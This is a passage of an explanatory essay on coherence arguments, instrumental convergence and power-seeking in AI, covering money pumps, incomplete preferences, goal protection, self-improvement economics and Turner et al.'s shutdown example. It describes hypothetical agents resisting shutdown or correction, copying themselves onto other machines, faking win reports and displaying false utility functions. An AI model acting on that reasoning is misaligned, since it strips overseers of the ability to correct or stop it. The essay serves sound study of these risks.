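The agent reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would take Chicago because it prefers Chicago to Memphis. The second offer is therefore a choice between New York and Chicago, and the agent would take New York. That makes the first offer a choice between New York and Memphis minus a dollar, so the agent pays the dollar for Memphis, which it could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson shows that a longer series of offers can cost such an agent more than a million dollars.

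This argument relies on a principle he calls decision-tree separability, which says that what it is rational to choose at any point depends only on the options the agent can still reach, so options it has already passed up make no difference.

Circular preferences can therefore harm an agent that meets the wrong series of offers. But they are only one way of breaking the axioms, and Thornley objects that no theorem establishes a penalty for breaking them in other ways. Some of the results that writers on AI cite show that an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can be made to accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, but these results place no limits on preferences. Another, the complete class theorem, concerns policies that do worse than an alternative in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

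A commenter on Thornley's essay offered a short theorem of the required kind. Suppose an agent can name the price it would pay to switch from any state of the world to any other. If no series of switches that returns it to its starting state costs it money overall, its preferences can't be cyclic. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. The commenter had already conceded that the theorem assumes completeness, since an agent that can price every switch can compare any two states.

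### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic objection in 2018. He pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function if the outcomes are whole histories of the world. For any policy, let U(h, a) equal 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. An agent following the policy scores 1 at every step, and no agent can do better. The traveller who circles between three cities maximises the function that gives 1 to each leg of the journey.

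Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, restates the objection using the example of a creature that lies on the ground and twitches. The creature may value making exactly those twitches at those moments. Similarly, an airline could call a customer a money pump for paying to fly to Paris and then paying to fly home, but she wanted a few days in Paris. If every behaviour fits some utility function, we can't infer anything about what a future system will do from the fact that it will maximise expected utility.

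The claim that an agent maximises utility regains some content if utilities can depend only on the present state of the world, such as which city the agent is in. The round trip then counts as a mistake. But many sensible aims depend on what happened along the way. The shelves on 31 December don't show whether the workshop ran out of clips in June. The present state also never repeats exactly. When the traveller gets back to New York, it is older and remembers the trip, so strictly speaking it has never faced the same choice twice.

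Gustafsson faces the same problem, because an agent could escape his money pump by distinguishing "Memphis minus a dollar" from "Memphis minus a dollar that I needn't have paid". He replies that we should treat two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. This may be right for a theory of how agents ought to choose, but it is less useful for predicting a machine, whose choices might depend on a difference that no rational agent would care about.

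Another possible test is whether a utility function helps us predict the agent. We would already have to know every twitch to predict the twitching creature from its utility function, and a program that repeatedly prints "it twitches" is shorter and just as accurate. But someone who knows only that a chess engine favours winning can anticipate good moves in positions nobody has seen before. By this test, the engine is a maximiser in a useful sense and the creature is not. However, the result depends partly on what the observer knows. Someone with no idea how laptops work may predict theirs best by assuming it has goals, and that doesn't make the laptop dangerous.

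### Pressure towards consistency

Grace accepts that consistency doesn't logically exclude any behaviour, but argues that it could still make some kinds of behaviour much more likely than others. She adds that whether an agent is consistent depends on the preferences and beliefs that actually produce its behaviour, so an outsider can't show that it is consistent just by inventing a utility function that fits what it does.

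Her example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for less than the original $5 would have bought. Suppose the program works by weighing money against access to the gym, but gives them different weights in different comparisons. It is then wasting money by a standard it already applies, which gives it a reason to change. This would not follow if the program just liked agreeing to offers, which is another possible explanation of its choices.

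Grace describes three ways this could lead to a more consistent system. The program might correct itself, its makers might correct it, or a less wasteful program might replace it. Training on results is an example of makers correcting the program. If developers score a travelling agent by the money it has left at the end, training will tend to remove any habit of paying to go in circles, even though somebody could describe a utility function that values going in circles.

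Grace also argues that such corrections usually make a system more goal-directed. Suppose an agent values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones. Correcting this is more likely to make it value red balls at exactly twelve blue ones than to make it value one particular sequence of trades for its own sake. It will then collect balls much as before, but with less waste. She compares an inconsistent agent to a company that rotates three chief executives with different plans, each of whom spends time undoing the others' work, and which would get further if it kept any one of them.

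It is unclear how strong this pressure is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists what an agent would need to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, realistically stand to lose enough to make fixing it a priority, treat that loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences. The gym program wastes at least a dollar a week. If a fix costs $500 and saves only a dollar a week, it takes nearly ten years to pay for itself. Grace observes that humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become consistent and still give incompatible answers to Allais's puzzle. But software may be far easier to alter than a human brain, so this comparison doesn't show that the pressure on AI systems will be weak.

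The pressure also applies only to systems that already have something like preferences. A thermostat or a twitching robot has no preferences to make consistent. Grace's argument is therefore a reason to expect systems with aims to pursue them more effectively over time, but it doesn't explain how a system without aims would acquire them.

### Agents that leave some options unranked

Thornley himself challenges completeness. An agent that prefers neither of two options may be indifferent, meaning that it likes them equally, or it may have what he calls a preferential gap, meaning that it doesn't rank them at all. We can tell which by improving one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever one gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to decide when the egg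 comes with a dollar.

Let A be the egg, A+ the egg plus a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. No utility function can represent this. If having no preference meant having equal utility, A and A+ would both have the same utility as B, and therefore as each other, even though the agent prefers A+.

Such an agent seems easy to exploit. Suppose it owns A+ and someone offers to trade it for B. The agent has no preference between the two, so it may accept. The same person then offers A for B, and the agent may accept again. If it makes both trades, it ends up with the egg but not the dollar, although it could have kept both.

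Thornley points out that the agent can avoid this loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A+ for B, it will refuse to trade B for A. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A to B. The agent can end up with A+ or B but never with A, and its preferences remain incomplete.

He also argues that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, assuming that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows what offers are coming and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule could make it choose against its preferences only by excluding Y for being worse than X and leaving Z, which the agent likes even less than Y. By transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, so an agent with foresight would never have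 turned down X for a choice between Y and Z.

Gustafsson replied in online comments that the rule gives up decision-tree separability. Once the agent holds the album, it can no longer get the egg plus the dollar, so he sees no reason why having turned them down earlier should count against taking the egg alone. He regards the rule as a form of "resolute choice", in which an agent sticks to a plan that its present options no longer support, and he argues against resolute choice at length in his book. He also observes that avoiding money pumps can't by itself justify the rule, because an agent could avoid them equally well by completing its preferences.

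Much of this dispute depends on whether we want to know how an agent ought to choose or how an AI system will choose. Separability is a plausible but disputed principle of rationality. To predict how AI systems will choose, we would also have to claim that capable systems will obey it. A developer could easily make a program record the options it has turned down and follow a rule that takes them into account, and the program would then lose nothing in trades of this kind. Gustafsson said that he didn't see why a focus on future consequences would be less plausible for artificial agents than for others. He may be right, but training could still produce systems that choose differently.

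The outcome matters for the other axioms too, because, as Thornley notes, Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. For continuity, Gustafsson claims to have only "almost a money-pump argument".

### A reason to fill the gaps

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with incomplete preferences might avoid every sure loss and still have a reason to complete them. Wentworth had earlier taken the opposite view, and he returned to the subject after Thornley proposed using incomplete preferences to build agents that accept being shut down.

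John and David imagine sharing a pizza, where either of them can veto a change of topping. David gives anchovy 3 points, pepperoni 2 and mushroom 1. John gives pepperoni 3, mushroom 2 and anchovy 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one of them vetoes any trade between anchovy and either of the other toppings. Together they behave like a single agent with a gap in its preferences.

Suppose John and David have mushroom on half of all evenings and someone offers to swap it for anchovy. On the other half they have anchovy and someone offers to swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes the first trade and David the second, so David averages 2 points and John 1.5. If they sign a contract never to veto these trades, they will have anchovy on half the evenings and pepperoni on the rest, which raises David's average to 2.5 and John's to 2. The contract has in effect completed the pair's preferences,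 with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

The contract can fail if the offers are unbalanced. Suppose John and David start with mushroom on a quarter of evenings and anchovy on the rest. David averages 2.5 points without the contract and 2.25 with it, so he won't sign. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a random draw when the contract is signed. John always gives up his veto, while David gives up his with a probability of one third. In expectation, three quarters of evenings are still anchovy, and the other quarter is pepperoni instead of mushroom. David now expects 2.75 points instead of 2.5, and John expects 1.5 instead of 1.25. Since the only expected change is from mushroom to pepperoni, the pair is better off by the preferences it started with.

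Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument and list several gaps in it. For example, they assume that both members expect the same offers, and that the members think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents*, Thornley agrees that an agent suffers avoidable losses if it refuses any trade that some part of it dislikes. But he objects that Wentworth and Lorell consider only this rule for choosing with incomplete preferences, when others are available.

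An agent that plans ahead could plan to replace mushroom with pepperoni and accept the anchovy trades this requires, without coming to prefer anchovy to mushroom. While it followed that plan, its choices would look like those of an agent with complete preferences. The argument therefore gives some reason to expect that capable agents will often act like maximisers, at least where they can foresee the trades on offer, but it doesn't show that their preferences must become complete.

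### Testing language models for consistency

Researchers have begun to check whether current AI systems have preferences consistent enough for any of this to apply. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes and asked language models to choose between pairs of them. They asked each question with the options in both orders, then looked for the utilities that best reproduced each model's answers.

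More capable models gave answers that fitted a utility function better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle like Omohundro's three cities. The utility of a lottery also came closer to the average utility of its outcomes as models improved. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest estimated utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Some of the estimates were disturbing, such as those implying that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

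Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell questioned measurements of this kind in *Randomness, Not Representation*, published the same year. They found that a model's expressed preferences can change with the format of the question, and that a model forced to choose can appear to have a preference that it doesn't express when it can give a neutral answer.

This criticism applies directly to completeness, because a model that has to pick one of two options will always appear to rank them, whether it prefers one, likes them equally or has no view. The low rate of circular preferences is some evidence of transitivity, but the format of the test almost guarantees that preferences look complete. Thornley's method would be more informative. Researchers could find pairs where a model's choice varies, improve one option slightly and see whether the model then chooses it consistently.

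The utilities are also ascribed goals, inferred from answers to questions. A model that says it would choose one outcome over another may not act to bring that outcome about when it has tools and a task to finish. The result from the open-ended questions is weak evidence of a link between stated choices and actions, since those questions still asked for words. Even so, the study counts against the view that language models have no stable preferences, and the trend with capability is what we would expect from Grace's argument.

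### What a consistent agent might want

The philosopher Adam Bales disputes all three claims that the argument from exploitation depends on. According to Harris's summary for the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford, these are that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict how an agent that maximises expected utility will behave.

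The third claim would be doubtful even if the first two were true. Three agents could satisfy every axiom and still value very different things. One values the number of clips on the workshop's shelves over the next fifty years, another values only how closely today's order resembles the one the clerk would have placed, and a third values pressing a particular button within the next minute. If someone offers each of them a spare warehouse and a backup power supply, the first has a good reason to accept. The second will accept only if the clerk would, and the third has no use for either if it can already reach the button.

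All three are expected-utility maximisers, so consistency can't explain the differences between them. The axioms govern how an agent's preferences fit together and how it weighs risks, but they leave it free to care about anything. For example, if every action had only one possible result, the axioms would require little more than that the agent rank outcomes from best to worst. Such a ranking alone gives no reason to conclude that the agent will gather resources or resist being switched off.

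That conclusion needs a separate premise, that the agent cares about results some way in the future that extra resources or a longer life would help bring about. Omohundro assumes much of this premise by defining intelligent systems as goal-seeking. The premise may well hold for many future systems, since developers train them on long tasks and buyers want results. But the support for it comes from these facts about training and markets, not from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

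## Why very different goals lead to learning, self-improvement and goal protection

An agent that cares about results beyond the immediate future has a reason to improve itself, almost regardless of what those results are. For example, a robot built only to win chess games would win more of them with better software. Omohundro calls self-improvement a "drive", meaning a tendency he expects unless something counteracts it.

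Other considerations can outweigh a drive. In his 2007 talk, Omohundro said that an agent need not follow a drive that contradicts its top-level goals, though ignoring it has an economic cost. Suppose the workshop agent's goal includes never altering its own software. It will keep comparing suppliers slowly, and the workshop will get fewer clips for its money, but the argument doesn't imply that the agent will alter its software anyway.

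### From self-knowledge to goal protection

Omohundro's argument begins with actions that change the agent itself. Finding a better supplier improves one order, while finding a better way to compare suppliers improves every later order, which Omohundro describes as "better performance forever". Mistakes in these changes last just as long. If a careless rewrite turned "keep clips in stock" into "keep the scanner count high", the agent would pursue the wrong goal from then on, so it has a reason to build a detailed model of itself before it changes anything.

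With such a model, the agent can look for improvements. Some need no extra resources, only a different division of what it has. Suppose the agent spends ten hours a week comparing suppliers and ten checking the stock. If one more hour of comparing would save 30 clips and one less hour of checking would lose 10, it should keep moving hours to comparing until the last hour spent on each task is worth the same. Omohundro calls this the resource balance principle and applies it to everything from the size of a body's organs to the space a program gives each of its memories. A memory is worth keeping only if it will help with later decisions, so a system should store what it learned about tigers in full and may forget an event that will never recur.

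The next step is to make the agent's goals explicit. Early systems may have goals buried in their code, like the workshop program that orders whenever fewer than 500 clips remain. An agent that can foresee its own future will expect later versions to rewrite themselves too, and those versions will need a clear statement of its present goals if they are to serve them. This step is harder than Omohundro makes it sound. The 500-clip rule fits the goals of never running out, keeping at least 500 clips, and giving supplier A regular business. An agent that wrote its goal down would have to pick one of these, and the rule alone doesn't determine which.

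Once the agent has an explicit goal, it has a reason to protect that goal, for example by locking copies of it in safe places. Omohundro doubts that designers could stop this process by forbidding self-improvement, because an intelligent system would treat a barrier around its code as a problem to solve. If its designers gave it an aversion to editing its code, it might build a second program to do the improved computations.

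That workaround depends on the aversion being narrow. An agent equally averse to having another program do the work would have no reason to build one. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, note that a utility function could penalise every self-modification. But this would also rule out harmless changes, such as one that speeds up a calculation, and they think it may be hard to permit only those. Designers would therefore find it difficult to give an aversion the right scope, which is a weaker claim than Omohundro's view that the task is hopeless.

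### Bostrom's list and its conditions

Bostrom's 2012 paper lists five instrumental goals that he expects many intelligent agents to share. The table below gives the main conditions he attaches to them.

| Instrumental goal | Why it usually helps | When it loses its value |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | When the goal doesn't extend into the future, or a copy can carry on the work |
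| Keeping the same final goals | A later self with the same goals will work for them | When a change would serve the present goals better, for example by winning other agents' trust |
| Better reasoning and knowledge | The agent makes better decisions | When they cost more than they bring, a reliable adviser can supply them, or the goal requires ignorance |
| Better technology | The agent gets more from the same inputs | When developing it costs more than the agent's projects would gain |
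| More resources | The agent can carry out larger or additional projects | When the agent has no use for more, which he expects to be rare once technology is advanced |

Other writers have extended the list. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) adds keeping one's options open, and suggests that many, if not all, of these goals are ways of gaining or keeping power.

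Most of the conditions in the table concern resources, time or what other agents will do. The paperclip maker and the chess player can therefore face the same tradeoff when deciding whether to learn something, even though their goals differ.

### What information is worth

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, as the agent calculates it before seeing the information.

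The proof compares choosing with and without the information. An agent without it has to pick one action a for every case, so the best it can expect is the largest value of Σ P(e) · E[u(a) | e] over all actions. Here e is something the information might reveal, P(e) is its probability, and E[u(a) | e] is the action's expected utility if e is true. An agent with the information can pick the best action for each e. It could still choose the same action every time, so it can't expect to do worse, and it can expect to do better if some possible finding would change its choice.

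Suppose an agent can use either of two methods, one worth 100 and the other worth 0, and has no idea which is which. If it picks one at random, it expects 0.5 × 100 = 50. A free test identifies the better method 80 per cent of the time, so an agent that follows the test expects 0.8 × 100 = 80. The test is therefore worth 30, whether the units are paperclips, chess victories or patients cured.

This gives agents with very different goals the same reason to run the test, as long as the method they use affects how well they achieve those goals. An agent that values only pressing a button within the next minute would value both methods at 0, so it would gain nothing from the test.

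Information is also worthless when it can't change the agent's choice. If the agent thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the first method is better, it expects 90 from using it. When the test, which is right 80 per cent of the time, favours the second method, the probability that the second is better rises only to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31 per cent. The agent will use the first method whatever the test shows, so it has no reason to run the test.

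Good's result assumes that the information is free. A test that costs 40 isn't worth running if the agent will use the chosen method only once, because it brings in only 30. If the agent will use the method twice, the test brings in 60, so it is worth running. Learning is therefore worth more the more often an agent expects to use what it learns.

The result also assumes that gathering information doesn't change how others behave. If supplier A learns that the workshop knows B is bankrupt, A may raise its prices. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström make a similar exception in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020). They expect almost any agent to gain by becoming more rational, unless others would treat it worse for being rational or its final goal partly involves being irrational.

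### Self-improvement as an investment

An agent that improves itself gives up some work now in order to do more later. Suppose the workshop agent has T days left, and can spend the first c of them improving its software so that it then works faster by a share g. Without the improvement, it does T days' worth of work. With it, the agent does (T − c)(1 + g). The improvement pays only if

T > c(1 + g)/g.

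If the improvement takes 10 days and makes the agent 20 per cent faster, the agent will get more done by improving itself first only if it has more than 10 × 1.2/0.2 = 60 days left. With 100 days left, it would do 90 × 1.2 = 108 days' worth of work after improving itself. With 30 days left, it would do only 20 × 1.2 = 24 days' worth, so it should skip the improvement and start on its orders.

Short tasks therefore weaken the incentive to self-improve. T measures how far ahead the agent's goal extends, which may be much shorter than the time the machine runs. If the owner gives the agent a new task each morning and it values nothing beyond that task, T is one day, even if the agent is used for years. But the incentive remains when improvements are quick to make. An upgrade that takes an hour and doubles the agent's speed saves time overall on any task that would otherwise take more than two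 hours.

The threshold rises if the improvement may fail. If the new software has a 50 per cent chance of working, the expected gain in speed is 10 per cent and the threshold is 110 days.

A worse failure would be an improved version that pursues different goals. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib uses this risk to challenge the idea that AIs would seek to improve themselves. People worry that they can't ensure a more capable AI will share their goals, and Salib argues that an AI would have the same worry about creating a more capable successor or improving itself.

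Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the faster workshop agent will have a different goal and order no clips. Its expected speed is then 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 times the old speed, and the threshold rises from 60 days to 135. If the chance is one in six, the expected speed is 1.2 × 5/6 = 1 times the old speed, so the improvement never increases the expected number of clips, however long the horizon.

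Salib's objection is strongest when the gain is small. If the improvement made the agent eleven times as fast, it would be worth making over a long enough horizon even with a 90 per cent chance of a changed goal, since 11 × 0.1 is more than 1. This assumes that a successor with a different goal would merely be useless. If the successor might spend the workshop's money working against the original goal, the agent should accept much less risk. Many improvements also leave the goal alone, such as moving to a faster computer or getting better data about suppliers. And an agent that could verify its successor's goals would have little reason to refuse an improvement. So the objection mainly gives an agent a reason to avoid deep changes it can't check. Omohundro made part of the same point when he said systems would deliberate carefully before modifying themselves.

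None of this is needed to explain why an AI system would do AI research assigned by a developer. A system that writes training code for the next model because someone asked it to is doing its task, as it would be if asked to translate a contract. The developer decides whether the investment is worthwhile, usually over a much longer period than the system's task takes. AI could therefore speed up its own development, as Drexler describes, and doing such work is not evidence that a system has a drive to improve itself. Salib's worry could still apply if the system had lasting goals of its own, because it might then have a reason to do the work badly or to shape its successor's goals.

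### Judging a new goal by the old one

If an agent can change its final goal, it needs some standard for deciding whether to do so. Miller and colleagues give the example of a paperclip maker that considers making thumbtacks instead. When it decides, its goal is still to make paperclips, so it judges both goals by how many paperclips each would produce. If it expects to make 1,000 paperclips a week under the old goal, and 5,000 thumbtacks and no paperclips under the new one, it keeps the old goal because thumbtacks don't count toward it.

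Even a modest addition to a goal can fail this test. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a text on Omohundro's website, describes someone trying to make a chess robot play checkers as well. The robot would resist because playing checkers would leave it less time for chess.

An agent's final goal may also allow for different circumstances from the start. For example, an agent might want one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Miller and colleagues point out that such an agent doesn't need a new utility function when somebody proves or disproves the conjecture.

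Omohundro allows three exceptions to goal protection, all of which arise because a utility function must be stored physically, such as in a computer's memory. One is an agent whose utility function refers to its own stored copy. If the agent values time during which that copy is set to zero, it can do best by overwriting it. Omohundro thinks nobody is likely to want such a system. Another exception arises when a utility function takes up a lot of memory. The agent may then delete parts it never expects to use, such as a part that applies only if a conjecture it believes to be true is false.

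Omohundro credits the third exception to the researcher Carl Shulman. An agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and show others that it has done so. Without this change, the agent would have no reason to take revenge after an attack, because doing so would leave it worse off. Others may not attack once they believe the agent would want revenge.

Miller and colleagues extend this to promises. In their example, an AI promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it. Her niceness adds 10 to the AI's utility, and giving the reward subtracts 3. Once Alice has been nice, the AI gains nothing by rewarding her. Alice foresees this and isn't nice, so the AI gets 0. But if the AI visibly changes its utility function so that it strongly dislikes breaking promises, Alice can trust it, and the AI gets 10 − 3 = 7 by its original utility function.

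They give three conditions that are likely to account for most such changes. The AI must expect the change to serve its old utility function better, it must care about how other agents will treat it, and those agents must be able to observe at least part of its utility function. The last condition is hard to meet because an AI could display a false utility function. An AI that can rewrite itself also has more trouble earning trust through its reputation, because others know it can recover from a broken promise by making another visible change.

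How much an agent's goals would change depends on its surroundings. Miller and colleagues expect an AI far more powerful than everyone else to keep its goals, because it doesn't have to worry about how others treat it. They think AIs with many equally powerful competitors might give up almost all of their original goals and end up with nearly the same utility function, one suited to influencing each other.

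*Rational agents have universal drives* describes simpler bargains. A system that has become very poor might agree to promote a marketer's products for payment. For example, a chess robot that can't pay for electricity wins more games by spending half its time on advertising than by having no power.

In all these cases, the agent judges the change by its old goal. The cases therefore count against the prediction that an agent's goals will stay the same, but they support the reasoning behind that prediction.

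### When an agent does not protect its goal

Everitt and colleagues expressed Omohundro's argument mathematically and looked for situations in which it fails. At each step in their model, the agent acts in the world and also chooses the utility function or policy it will use from the next step on. It receives between 0 and 1 unit of utility per step and discounts each later step by a further factor of γ, which is less than 1. Its total utility is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

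Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a computer. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives 1 whatever happens. Suppose the agent normally gets an average of 0.6 per turn. If it uses the bug, it will make this turn's move as usual but play carelessly from then on, getting only 0.1 per turn by its original utility function. They distinguish three kinds of agent, which value these options differently.

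| Agent | How it values the future | Keep the utility function | Replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever utility function it will have at the time | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming that it will go on choosing as it does now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, allowing for how the change will affect its later choices | 6 | 1.5 |

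The realistic agent gets 0.6 for the present turn and expects 0.9 from all later ones, which makes 1.5.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can act optimally by replacing its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score. Afterwards it no longer cares about chess, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving to keep receiving that score. An ignorant agent is indifferent to changes to itself, so it might damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will make only changes that leave it choosing equally well by its original utility function. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, whereas this result covers every optimal policy.

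Omohundro's argument therefore applies only to agents that foresee how a change will affect their later choices and judge the future by their present goals. An agent may lack either ability, however intelligent it is in other respects. Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, since that is what they optimise. The other two types of agent they describe are more informative, because they show how a designer who overlooks self-modification could build an agent that doesn't protect its goal.

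Even for realistic agents, the result assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it and how. It covers changes to the agent's utility function and policy, but not to the information the agent receives. A realistic chess player might leave its utility function alone and still alter the chess program to report a win after every game.

Goal protection also makes a realistic agent difficult to correct. If its designers specified the utility function wrongly and want to change it, the agent will resist for the same reason that it refuses to use the bug. Everitt and colleagues add that if designers build an agent whose utility function changes as it learns what people value, a realistic agent will want to modify itself so that it stops learning.

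### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, the philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality doesn't require even a far-sighted agent to protect its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom rely only on means-rationality. Southan and his co-authors argue that abandoning a goal doesn't violate means-rationality, because the agent doesn't fail to take a required means to any goal it still has.

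A critic in the online discussion of Southan et al.'s *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* adapted one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She knows this but doesn't press the button. On the first day she has the goal and paints. On the second she doesn't paint, but she no longer has the goal. According to Southan et al., she is never means-irrational.

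An obvious reply is that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall and decides not to press the button. Southan and his co-authors call this the delay objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to make sure you will later lack the means to achieve a goal. If Marian threw away her paint on the first evening, she would fail on the second day at something she still wanted to do. But they argue that losing the goal itself is an exception, because when she fails to finish the wall, she no longer has the goal of finishing it.

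The critic answers that people are means-irrational when they don't take the necessary means to a goal, whether or not they later fail to achieve it. When Marian decides about the button, she can see that keeping her goal is a necessary means to a blue wall.

The critic seems to give the better account of Marian's decision, but the disagreement is partly about what counts as irrational, while Omohundro's argument depends on predicting what AI systems will do. An AI system that compares plans by whether the wall ends up blue will press the button, but one that counts a failure only if it still has the goal at the time may not. Southan says in the discussion that preserving a goal usually does make an agent more likely to achieve it, and that the paper doesn't predict what any AI will do. It claims only that means-rationality doesn't forbid giving the goal up.

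Other participants suspected that the argument assumes an extremely short-sighted agent. One of them imagined an agent choosing between two actions. Both produce ten paperclips, but the second also changes the agent's goal to making cakes. An agent that looks only at the next step is indifferent between them, whereas one that counts the paperclips it will make over its lifespan avoids the second. Planning two steps ahead can be enough to give an agent a reason to keep its goal. Southan replied that the argument doesn't depend on short-sightedness and applies to any rational agent.

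Another participant compared two kinds of agent. The first maximises the expected value of Σ V₀(sₜ), where sₜ is the state of the world at time t and V₀ is the agent's present way of valuing states. Like the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, it protects its goal. The second maximises the expected value of Σ Vₜ(sₜ), where Vₜ is its way of valuing states at time t. Like their hedonistic agent, it would rather have a goal that is very easy to achieve. The participant added that people had so far failed to find a satisfactory formula for an agent that doesn't care whether its goals change. The ignorant agent doesn't care either, but only because it mispredicts its own future.

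The same participant thinks developers will probably build agents of the first type, partly because people are roughly like that and partly because nobody has a good plan for building very useful AI that isn't. Southan found this plausible, but noted that it relies on assumptions about how AI will be built, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a claim about almost any superintelligence. Their claim about goal protection therefore narrows to agents that judge the future by their present goals, and we need evidence about designs and training to know how common those agents will be.

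### The chess robot's off switch

As Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), a chess robot has the same reason to stay switched on as the robot that fetches coffee. Suppose the chess robot wins five games a day and its owner is about to scrap it. If resisting has a 5 per cent chance of keeping it running for another 30 days, resisting yields 0.05 × 150 = 7.5 more expected wins than giving in.

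If the owner only switches the robot off overnight, when it has no games to play, the robot gains nothing by resisting. It may also lose all its future games if resisting makes the owner decide that it is dangerous. The robot may also not need to survive if something else will pursue its goal. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goal, where the weaker one might destroy itself to leave the stronger one in control. An agent of this kind has reason to survive only as far as its survival helps its goal to be pursued.

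Resources help for a similar reason. Almost any activity uses space, time, matter and energy, so a robot with more computers can play or study more chess. Omohundro warned in 2008 that without special precautions a chess robot would break into other machines to copy itself and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. In his 2007 talk he imagined it building a spaceship, because most resources are in space. He said this was most likely if the robot's time horizon was very long. A spaceship is an investment like the software upgrade, but with a much larger c, so a robot that cares only about tonight's tournament has no reason to build one.

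## How far the convergence claim has been proved and observed

Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence contains two claims. The first is that certain things, such as resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. From this he infers the second, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates the two and adds a stronger claim that warnings of disaster depend on, which is that many agents would pursue these things so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. We can call these three the usefulness claim, the pursuit claim and the catastrophe claim.

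Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that a billion dollars might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he would rather keep the time it would take. The usefulness claim can therefore be true of something that few agents pursue.

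The convergence claim can also be true for an uninteresting reason. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, every agent has a use for more of it, but Gallow points out that birthday candles are useful in the same sense if an agent can have them without giving anything up. The philosopher Nate Sharadin adds, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. If it means making success more probable, an agent that is already 99 per cent sure of delivering a pint of milk can gain at most one percentage point from a fleet of lorries.

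### What "most" reward functions favour

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked which actions would be best for most of the goals an agent might have. Their agent acts in a Markov decision process, a finite set of states with fixed probabilities for where each action leads. A reward function gives every state a number, and a discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards, as in Everitt and colleagues' model. The agent follows an optimal policy, which collects the highest possible discounted total reward.

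They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure an agent's power in a state s by

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V*(s, γ) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s, and E is the average over the reward functions under consideration. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

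Suppose the workshop's owner is about to shut the agent down. The agent can accept this, or it can stay on and pick one of nine lasting outcomes, such as a full storeroom, an empty one or one filled with gravel. We don't know what it values, so we draw a reward between 0 and 1 for each of the ten outcomes, independently and with every value equally likely. If it accepts shutdown, it gets one outcome, whose reward averages 0.5, so its power is 0.5. If it stays on, it can pick the best of nine outcomes, whose reward averages 0.9, so its power is 0.9. In the long run, accepting shutdown is best only if shutdown has the highest of the ten rewards, which happens in one case in ten because every outcome is equally likely to have the highest.

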